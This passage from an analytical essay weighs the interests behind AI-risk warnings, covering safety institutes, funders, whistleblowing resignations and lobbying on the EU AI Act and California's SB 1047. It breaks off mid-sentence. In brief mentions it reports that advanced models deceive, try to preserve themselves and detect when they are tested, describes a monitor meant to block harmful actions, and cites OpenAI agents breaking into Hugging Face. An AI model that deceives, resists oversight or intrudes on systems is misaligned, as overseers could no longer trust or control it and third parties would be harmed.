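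None of the strongest requests succeeded. No government imposed the moratorium, and Congress did not create the licensing agency Altman proposed. Biden's order partly met the pause letter's demand for tracking by requiring developers to report on their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Altman's testimony put licensing on the agenda, but the proposal failed before anyone could design a law that Congress would pass. Licensing might well have kept smaller developers out, but it never became law, so OpenAI did not achieve regulatory capture through it, whatever Altman intended.

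### What governments and companies gained

The governments gained people who could test frontier models, a skill civil services had largely lacked. By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. In 2024 Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million, and that August OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major models before and after release. These arrangements let officials check some of the companies' claims, as the tests of Mythos later showed, and rely less on the companies for technical knowledge.

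Testing let the companies cooperate with government without accepting a binding rule. They also gained official standing from the joint statement with a prime minister and from government tests of their models. Because the companies decided what access to give, they could influence what testers were able to study. According to the June 2023 announcement, this access was expected to help build better evaluations. That could give companies a say in test methods, though it doesn't show that they wrote the tests. In 2024 the British institute published its own software for running evaluations, which other testers can use without a company's permission.

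The institutes could have contributed to regulatory capture, in the form of weak rules, if ministers treated voluntary testing as a substitute for legislation. That is plausible, but the evidence that policy shifted in this way is poor. The British government had already chosen a light approach in its white paper of March 2023, before the executives met Sunak, and in Washington Altman asked for a binding rule. Showing that the institutes prevented stronger laws would require evidence that legislators dropped a bill because testing existed.

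Staff ties to AI developers raised a different concern. Byline Times (2023) noted that Paul Christiano, an adviser to the British taskforce, had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and that the responsible department did not answer when asked whether he still had a financial interest in the company. Christiano's research organisation was also a partner for the summit, and he later became head of AI safety at the American institute. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. Few people in 2023 understood these systems without having worked with or invested in their developers, so governments had to choose between expertise and independence. Requiring people to sell shares addresses financial interests but not cultural capture, which happens through friendships and habits of thought.

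Sunak later asked for official advice on becoming a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, according to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025). A job two years after the summit is weak evidence about his decisions in 2023, when he was prime minister and Anthropic was one of three companies involved. But it shows that a company can gain a former leader's contacts and experience after he has helped create the body that tests its models.

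### The institutes since 2025

Both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute. Ministers told it to concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would still make voluntary testing agreements and evaluate dangers to national security, but the administration also wanted it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

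The British institute has continued to study whether people could lose control of AI systems, so its new name did not end work on the danger that the 2023 warnings described. But ministers who create a body can also take away its purpose. The turn towards security suited two governments that wanted to compete in AI and still had to deal with weapons and hacking. It also moved the British institute back towards the concerns in the AI Council's memo.

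CAISI still evaluates some companies' models, according to the Los Angeles Times' September 2026 report *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Neither CAISI nor the British institute issues licences. Andrew Strait, who had recently left the British institute, said in the same report that AI, unlike aviation or restaurants, still has no universal standards for safety testing.

Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, pointed out that the companies again calling for caution in September 2026 did not ask for more oversight from CAISI, although it was equipped to provide it. Instead, he said, they proposed to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators, including embedded evaluators (outside testers with lasting access inside a company). Stosz now works at Transluce, a laboratory that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. His employer could gain from the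 arrangement he criticised, which makes his criticism somewhat more credible, but he also chairs a forum that is drafting standards for such evaluators and would benefit if companies had to follow them.

OpenAI's request has changed a good deal since 2023, when Altman agreed with a senator that an agency should be able to put a company like his out of business. OpenAI may have more to lose now. It may also see asking for a licensing agency as futile because President Trump rejects new regulation. OpenAI representatives gave something like the second reason when they argued that independent auditors are necessary if the government won't regulate. Political conditions don't fully explain the choice, because the companies could have asked to give CAISI more access without any new law.

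### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 warnings often say they drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint in September 2026. She told the Associated Press that militaries already use AI systems to kill people, and she thought renewed talk of existential risk made such problems a lower priority.

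In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects that the movements most concerned with them receive "outsized resources". AlgorithmWatch works on present harms, so it would benefit if donors moved their money there. The forum post *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't* argues that attention to extinction has probably not reduced attention to current harms.

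The objection assumes that existential risks and immediate harms compete for limited attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced by gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

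Three groups of participants read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, one about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

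If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower. The results for those ratings were:

| Experiment | What people rated about immediate harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
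| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment makes the test stricter because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some would seem to be confirmed by chance.

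Six of the seven effects are positive, which is the opposite of distraction, but only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce it. Its estimate of +0.11 had an unadjusted P of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95 percent interval of

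0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or about −0.18 to +0.40

So the third experiment is compatible with a small distracting effect but not with one as large as 0.42. The second experiment also included Britons and had each person rate only one statement per category, either of which might explain part of the difference.

Overall, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and considered immediate harms more likely, even after reading about extinction. The paper's title is slightly stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi report in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

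Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, write from the perspective of campaigners in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the warnings of 2023 probably did not influence governments through mass pressure from voters. Direct contact between scientists, executives and ministers is a more likely route, and the British record contains many examples of it.

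The survey results can't settle the objection for governments, because a participant can rate every danger highly, while a ministry has a limited budget and few people who understand AI, and parliament has time for a limited number of bills. Officials who work on a summit on frontier models could have worked on something else. The experiments also measured opinions immediately after participants read five headlines, whereas a minister may hear the same arguments from the same advisers for years. Asking participants to rank the dangers against each other would have been closer to the choice a minister faces. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings, but based their conclusion about distraction on the separate ratings.

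The evidence that warnings about extinction drew governments away from present harms is mixed. In 2023 Britain's taskforce moved from building national capability and improving public services towards safety research, so the work it displaced was not mainly on bias or surveillance. In 2025 ministers told the institute to stop focusing on bias, but they gave security as the reason and also removed the word "safety" from its name, so the change is hard to blame on people who warn about extinction. The European Union legislated on present harms in the same period, and Oldenburg and Papyshev credit critical AI scholars with informing its AI Act. A proper test would compare staff and spending on discrimination, privacy and surveillance before and after 2023, both in countries whose leaders took up the warnings and in those whose leaders did not.

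## Researchers who warn, and the organisations and funders behind them

AlgorithmWatch's complaint about "outsized resources" raises the question of who pays the people who warn of extinction, and whether the warnings bring in the money. Many of these people have nothing to sell, but they can still gain research grants, a new institute, supporters for a campaign or a seat on an official committee. Two of their most important donors also invested in Anthropic, so some critics suspect that the researchers and the company are running a single campaign.

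### Academics without a product

Geoffrey Hinton had little to gain from warning about AI. He left Google in May 2023, aged 75, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He added that the company had acted very responsibly. He was already one of the most famous researchers in his field, and he didn't found a laboratory or a campaign group after leaving. The Nobel Prize in Physics that he shared in 2024 gave his warnings a larger audience, but he won it for work on neural networks from the 1980s.

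Geoffrey Hinton's warnings still served the interests of AI safety as a research field. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others asked technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and some of that money would go to academics who study it. Companies could easily ignore such requests. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but it disbanded the team ten months later.

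Bengio, who shared the Turing Award (the main prize in computing) with Hinton and Yann LeCun, has gained much more institutionally. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he recalled feeling "desperate" about AI three years earlier. In November 2023 the British government chose him to chair what became the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. An official told a parliamentary committee that he also sits on a subcommittee of Canada's advisory council on AI, according to openparliament.ca.

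Yoshua Bengio's warnings may have helped him get his government posts, but governments would have considered him anyway, because he was among the most cited researchers in the field and had founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute. The Canadian subcommittee he sits on also includes Joëlle Pineau, who used to lead AI research at Meta, so predicting catastrophe wasn't a requirement for membership.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory. LawZero (2025) described the launch as a response to evidence that the most advanced models deceive people and try to preserve themselves. The laboratory aims to build "Scientist AI", a system that answers questions truthfully and doesn't pursue goals of its own. Scientist AI is intended partly to supervise other AI systems, by estimating the probability that an action they propose is harmful and blocking the action if that probability exceeds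 a set threshold. LawZero started with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Fortune reported that the donors included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. The total passed $35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation that August.

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero. At about 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, that is roughly six times everything LawZero had raised by August 2025. This was eight days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that made headlines worldwide. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* connects the two events, saying that LawZero's mission had become more important in recent weeks as researchers came forward.

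The September warnings can't have started the process, though. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) had already named LawZero as a possible area of cooperation. Five days later, Canada's AI minister said the government had signed a letter of intent to back the laboratory, which wanted to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). At most, the warnings may have affected the final amount or the publicity.

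Bengio's own warnings are a more plausible cause, since he traces LawZero to his change of direction in 2023. But the two governments had another reason to pay, which had also moved Britain in 2023. In LawZero (2026), the press release about the funding, the Canadian minister welcomes "sovereign AI capacity" and his German colleague "technological sovereignty". The money will pay for computers in Canada and an office in Berlin. Canada had also financed Mila since 2017, long before Bengio warned of extinction, so it might well have funded his next project whatever its subject. The warnings probably do more to explain why the project is about safety than why Canada paid for it.

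Bengio, too, now has a dual role: he warns about advanced AI, and his laboratory, LawZero, could supply independent safeguards if governments required them on AI systems. LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures", and a year later two governments became its largest announced backers. This needn't affect its research, but a laboratory that depends on public money for "sovereign" technology may find it harder to criticise those governments' AI policies.

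In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that his work at LawZero had made him very confident that there was a solution. This is evidence against the simplest cynical theory, that people in his position become ever more alarmed because alarm attracts donations, but it is weak evidence, because a laboratory about to ask for money also benefits if its founder believes that its method will work. LeCun, who has similar academic credentials, doesn't think that today's systems pose catastrophic risks, so credentials alone can't settle who is right.

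### Employees who give something up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI policy and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk about $1.7 million, which he estimated was roughly 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox published the terms in May, OpenAI said it would not enforce them, and he kept his shares.

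Kokotajlo's departure had an unusually clear institutional effect, because OpenAI changed its contracts. It did so more because of the embarrassing documents than because of anything he had said about catastrophe. In June he and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies asked for a general right to warn the public without retaliation. He now leads an AI safety advocacy organisation, so he has an institutional agenda of his own.

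Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry, and the post had more than 115 million views within a day or so. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he claimed that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He asked researchers to demand different conditions. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he also suggested agreements between rival companies on the pace of development, or a temporary ban on certain advances.

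Coxon did not expose any misconduct at Anthropic. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that the pressure to win might later lead companies to cut corners or skip steps in supervising their models. He also thought exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China helped people justify going faster.

He had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff had to stay for six before any of their shares vested (became theirs to keep). He told Mills that he therefore no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He is right about Anthropic, but nobody has published the value of the shares he gave up, and he still owns shares in OpenAI. Those would probably lose value if companies agreed to the ban he suggested, and might gain value if his post only convinced investors that AI is extremely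 powerful.

Both resignations are costly signals, and Kokotajlo's is the easier one to interpret. He was willing to give up a known and very large sum specifically to be free to criticise OpenAI. He got the money back, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused to sign. Coxon could have said the same things two months later and been richer. This suggests that he was in a hurry or really did not want to go on building these systems, and either fits a sincere belief. However, someone who expects catastrophe within a few years has less use for shares that pay off later, so giving them up is a smaller sacrifice for a believer.

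A researcher who resigns and gives up shares probably isn't warning about AI in order to raise their value, but may still want attention, the respect of friends or a new career as an advocate. Most people who resign over a principle have several reasons, which can include disliking the job.

A sacrifice doesn't make the warning true either. Coxon had worked with the models directly, which makes some of his claims more credible. He told Mills that models recognise when someone is testing them and reason about it, and other researchers with access can check that. Working on pretraining doesn't give anyone comparable knowledge of whether AI will kill everyone by 2030. Colleagues with the same access stayed. Some presumably disagree with Coxon about the danger, and others agree but draw a different conclusion, so people who count only the resignations will overestimate how far insiders agree.

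### The employee who stays, and the companies' response

Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Coxon's who stayed at Anthropic, leads work there on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The day after Coxon's post, Hubinger publicly called him "correct" and estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

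Hubinger kept his salary and his position, so his statement lacks the evidence of sincerity that a resignation provides. His warning that AI could kill everyone may make Anthropic's product sound powerful. But he also said that the company has no plan for controlling a superintelligence, which makes Anthropic look bad and gives legislators a reason not to leave the matter to the company. An employee who only wanted to help his employer would have left that part out. His estimate of 10 percent is a personal judgement, not derived from any measurement.

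People who stay can also influence what the company does by running safety tests or arguing for a delay, which Coxon can no longer do. Their warnings may strengthen the case for giving safety teams more staff and computing power. Such open criticism from a senior employee is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates dissent, which may help it recruit people who worry about safety.

Coxon had accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing and gambling with people's lives. According to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, the companies treated his post as an opportunity to highlight their own safety efforts and present themselves as the cautious leaders of the market. Four days after the post, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the leading companies to slow down together. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for years, and an OpenAI spokesperson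 mentioned its recent pause in training.

They could do this because Coxon's warning made two claims that are easy to separate. One is that AI is extremely dangerous, which the companies had said themselves since 2023. The other is that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop it. A company can accept the first claim, express concern and offer safety measures that it designs itself, while still deciding alone whether to develop AI. Kokotajlo, who had advised Coxon before the resignation, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will".

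It is hard to know how much of the response was due to Coxon. Both companies had just disclosed serious incidents with their own models and had other reasons to talk about safety. Amodei may also have been working on his essay before the resignation. The companies' proposals overlap with Coxon's, which also included agreements on pace. If they eventually slow down in a way that outsiders can verify, he will have got part of what he asked for, even if the companies' reputations also improve.

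### Moskovitz, Tallinn and their shares in Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give their money away through their foundation, Good Ventures. It has no staff and works closely with Coefficient Giving, which the couple co-founded, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it has given away about $7 billion, mostly the couple's money, and is on course to give $2 billion this year. Much of the money goes to global health and farm animals.

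One of Coefficient's larger AI grants was $36 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, a non-profit it had helped to start. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to analyse what had happened. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that groups of this kind "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so, but it's plausible, because governments spent very little on this kind of work before 2023.

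Berger also said that Coefficient became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, when people found the subject weird. The large public warnings of 2023 therefore can't explain why this funding began. To some extent the funding led to the warnings, because donors convinced by earlier arguments paid for organisations that then trained, employed or publicised people who warn about AI. Since 2023, the warnings and the funding have probably influenced each other.

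Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and supports many smaller groups through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. LawZero lists him, Coefficient and the Future of Life Institute among its donors.

Some of the philanthropic money pays for people who work inside government. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the institute trains specialists in AI and biosecurity and places them in the US federal government or in think tanks. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows, including some in congressional offices that worked on AI. Berger told Smith that regulators might later hire the experts whom philanthropy supports now. A fellow who helps to draft a bill may well have more influence than a famous scientist who gives a speech. Fellows can also supply expertise that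 doesn't come from the companies. But if most fellows share one donor's outlook, officials may come to share it too, through the same mechanism as cultural capture by an industry.

Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first large investment round, which Tallinn led and which raised $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). The size of Moskovitz's present stake isn't public. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled site whose figures need checking, puts it at 0.8 to 2.5 percent of the company and reports that he moved $500 million of it into a non-profit vehicle in November 2025. If so, he can't personally profit from that part, though causes he supports can.

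Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and went to work for the company in 2025. But Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

The overlap may soon grow much larger. Anthropic's founders and many employees plan to donate shares, and the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the combined assets at $370 billion. If the owners gave away a tenth each year, the donations would be $37 billion, more than eighteen times what Coefficient expects to spend in 2026. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but he hopes to advise some of these donors.

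The Next Web concludes that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. If a safety group campaigned for a strict law and the law halved Anthropic's share price, the donations available to that group would shrink. This gives grantees a reason to go easy on Anthropic, even if no donor ever mentions the subject. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that potential recipients are wary of relying on one company's fortunes because they saw grants from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX vanish when it collapsed in 2022.

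### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, who now co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, uses the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" for what he regards as an organised campaign of fear. Erick Erickson set out the details in a Townhall column, and he says Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of it. According to the column, groups that receive Tallinn's money were the first to spread Coxon's post, Coxon once held a scholarship from Good Ventures, and the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before he posted. In his account, Congress would then create an approval process that Anthropic could afford and start-ups couldn't, and experts with the same donors would advise the new agency.

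The column gets at least one fact wrong, because Tallinn, not Moskovitz, led the 2021 investment round. Its other details, if correct, show less than it claims. The 18 minutes suggest Coxon spoke to a newspaper in advance, as OpenAI did before it announced GPT-2. A scholarship in 2022 suggests he moved among people who worry about AI. The best evidence of coordination is that Kokotajlo advised him, but Kokotajlo is one of the AI companies' harshest critics. Nothing in the column shows that anyone at Anthropic, or any donor, was involved in the resignation.

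Defenders of the funders reply that open funding isn't coordination. Donors look for people who already agree with them, so grantees tend to say similar things without being told to. Tallinn and Coefficient were funding AI safety work years before Anthropic existed, so they can't have started in order to raise the value of their Anthropic shares. The same belief about AI probably led them to fund that work and to invest in a company that promised to be careful. Their investments may still affect what they fund now.

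Another reply is that many grantees attack the companies. The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 pause letter. When it graded AI developers in 2025, Anthropic got the highest overall mark, which was only a C+, and no company got better than a D for its preparations against existential dangers. An investor protecting his shares would hardly pay for a campaign to halt the product. This is a good argument against the idea of a single plan, but a weaker one against the idea that Anthropic benefits, since Yandle's bootleggers also profited from other people's sincere campaign.

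Critics of regulation have rich backers too. Industry hired most of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, as Wei and colleagues noted, and investors who oppose strict AI laws now spend heavily on elections. This doesn't refute Sacks's allegations, but it means that having wealthy donors doesn't show which side is distorting policy. Some donors also don't belong clearly to one side. Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on, gave money to LawZero, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told President Trump that there had been too much alarmism about AI.

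To support the charge, someone would need evidence that donors directed what groups said, such as a grant that depended on a particular statement, or one that a donor withdrew after the recipient criticised Anthropic. Researchers could also test the charge without leaked documents, by comparing how often groups that Moskovitz or Tallinn fund, and similar groups that they don't, publicly criticise Anthropic and OpenAI for the same conduct. If the funded groups were consistently milder towards Anthropic, the investments would be a likely reason, although donors might have picked groups that already preferred it. To check for that, researchers would have to compare groups' statements from before and after their first grant. Statements from before 2021, when neither man had a stake in Anthropic, wouldn't help, because the company hardly existed.

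## Laws that companies sought to soften: the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047

OpenAI tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act and opposed California's Senate Bill 1047. Anthropic wanted a softer version of the California bill, even though it told the governor that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away. If AI companies warned of catastrophe mainly to get laws that keep competitors out, as Sacks claims, they should have welcomed these strict bills.

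### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, regulates AI mainly according to how it is used. A system that screens job applicants or marks exams counts as "high-risk", and its provider must keep records, allow for human oversight and meet other strict requirements. General-purpose models were hard to fit into this scheme, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. Legislators had to decide whether the strict duties should fall on a model's developer or on the company that uses it for a high-risk purpose.

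Microsoft and Google wanted the duties to fall on the company with the risky use. OpenAI took a similar position in 2022, as Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, showed from documents that the Commission released under freedom of information rules. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials that June and said they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. An official who knew about the meeting told Perrigo that OpenAI had not explained what good regulation would look like. In September OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper with four main requests:

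- general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, its language model at the time, should not count as high-risk by default;
- legislators should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work, and rely on labelling instead;
- minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting a job description or exam questions for a person to check, should not count as high-risk;
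- developers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first.

The white paper also described OpenAI's safety measures at length and called them "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summed up its message as "trust us to self-regulate".

Perrigo contrasts this lobbying with OpenAI's public calls for regulation. The dates weaken the contrast somewhat, because OpenAI wrote the white paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and it may have changed its mind in between. But in May 2023, the month of his testimony, Altman said that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act and that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply, a threat he soon withdrew.

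### What the European law ended up requiring

Perrigo compared OpenAI's requests with the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023. That text met the first two requests and contained an exemption close to the third. Perrigo reports no change matching the fourth. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group.

The June text was only Parliament's negotiating position, but OpenAI also got most of what it wanted in the law that the EU adopted a year later. General-purpose models are not high-risk by default, providers must mark AI-generated content, and systems that only do a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk category. But the Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25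 calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

The close match between OpenAI's requests and the law is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the law. Microsoft and Google wanted much the same, and the Commission's original scheme already classified systems by use, so legislators had their own reasons to base the high-risk label on how a model is used rather than on the model itself. The exemption for minor uses is the best evidence of OpenAI's influence, because it appeared after the white paper and, in Leufer's words, "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But Perrigo cites no official who says the idea came from OpenAI.

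Google seems to have had a similar partial success. In 2021 it asked the EU to clarify that the Act didn't cover open-source software. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) says the final Act granted this exemption. But the clause it quotes doesn't apply to open-source systems that are high-risk, that fall under the Act's bans or that must meet its transparency rules. Non-profit groups such as Creative Commons had also campaigned for lighter rules on open-source AI.

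The French developer Mistral, founded in April 2023, wanted the AI Act to regulate products but not the underlying models. One of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for developers of foundation models with codes of conduct, which would at first carry no penalties. The final Act kept binding duties, but it spares developers of open-source models some of the paperwork unless the model poses a systemic risk. This suited Mistral because it published several of its models.

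Mistral's side argued that strict duties would stop Europe from catching up with American developers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that both companies and governments claim a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and calls this claim the "Regulation Sacrifice". Since the French government wanted a national champion anyway, it is hard to tell how far Mistral persuaded it. Mistral's leaders were not warning of human extinction, and some people who did warn of catastrophe lobbied for stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute, for example, urged legislators to bring general-purpose systems under the Act.

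In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

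Signing the code is weak evidence that a company wanted regulation, because the Act binds developers whether or not they sign, and signing gives them a simpler way to show compliance. The code's content is more informative. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to write a framework for managing severe risks, much like the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already adopted voluntarily. The experts who told Wei and colleagues in 2024 that such policies would set the agenda for regulation were therefore at least partly right.

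The European case comes closest to capture by weak rules. The documents show that companies tried to lighten their duties, and an early amendment that would have made general-purpose systems high-risk was dropped. The companies may or may not have caused that change, and the public probably didn't lose by it, since applying the full high-risk requirements to every general-purpose system might have burdened harmless uses for little benefit. The result also doesn't seem to protect the companies from new competitors, because the heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall on the largest ones, including OpenAI's.

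### California's SB 1047

The link between warnings and legislation is more direct in California. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement.

SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and required more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. It also covered versions of these models that someone else had spent at least $10 million modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, submit to outside audits and report safety incidents. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down, take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe and send the attorney general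 a statement of compliance, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. The state could have sued companies that did not comply. The bill was meant to prevent events that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

SB 1047's strongest support came from researchers who weren't selling AI models. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no licence and relied on companies' own assessments of risk. They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should have no objection to being accountable for them. But companies would have to pay for audits and protocols even if no catastrophe ever happened, which weakens that argument.

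Musk said California should probably pass SB 1047, although it would have applied to xAI. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but argued that risks such as biological weapons concern national security and that the federal government should handle them. It also predicted that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing safety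 protocols, it did not say that any particular protocol or test was unreasonable.

### How Anthropic changed the bill

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic bargained over the text of SB 1047. In its letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood, but promised its support if the legislature made every change it listed. It objected mainly that the state could punish a company for an inadequate safety protocol before any harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted companies to decide what their protocols contained, and to face liability if a flawed one contributed to a catastrophe.

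The legislature amended the bill in August. Anthropic's second letter and other accounts of the amendments allow a rough test of preference attainment. The table scores each request as 1 if the amended bill met it in full, 0.5 if in part and 0 if not at all.

| Anthropic's request | Amended bill | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Let the quality of a safety protocol count when courts assess liability | Included | 1 |
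| Remove criminal penalties | Removed | 1 |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Abolished, but another agency took over some of its powers | 0.5 |
| Strictly limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Narrowed, but the attorney general could still seek court orders | 0.5 |
| Treat a modified model as new only if the modification costs $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million | 0.5 |
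| Drop the duty on cloud companies to identify large customers | Kept | 0 |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Not changed | 0 |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Still too broad for Anthropic | 0 |

The average is

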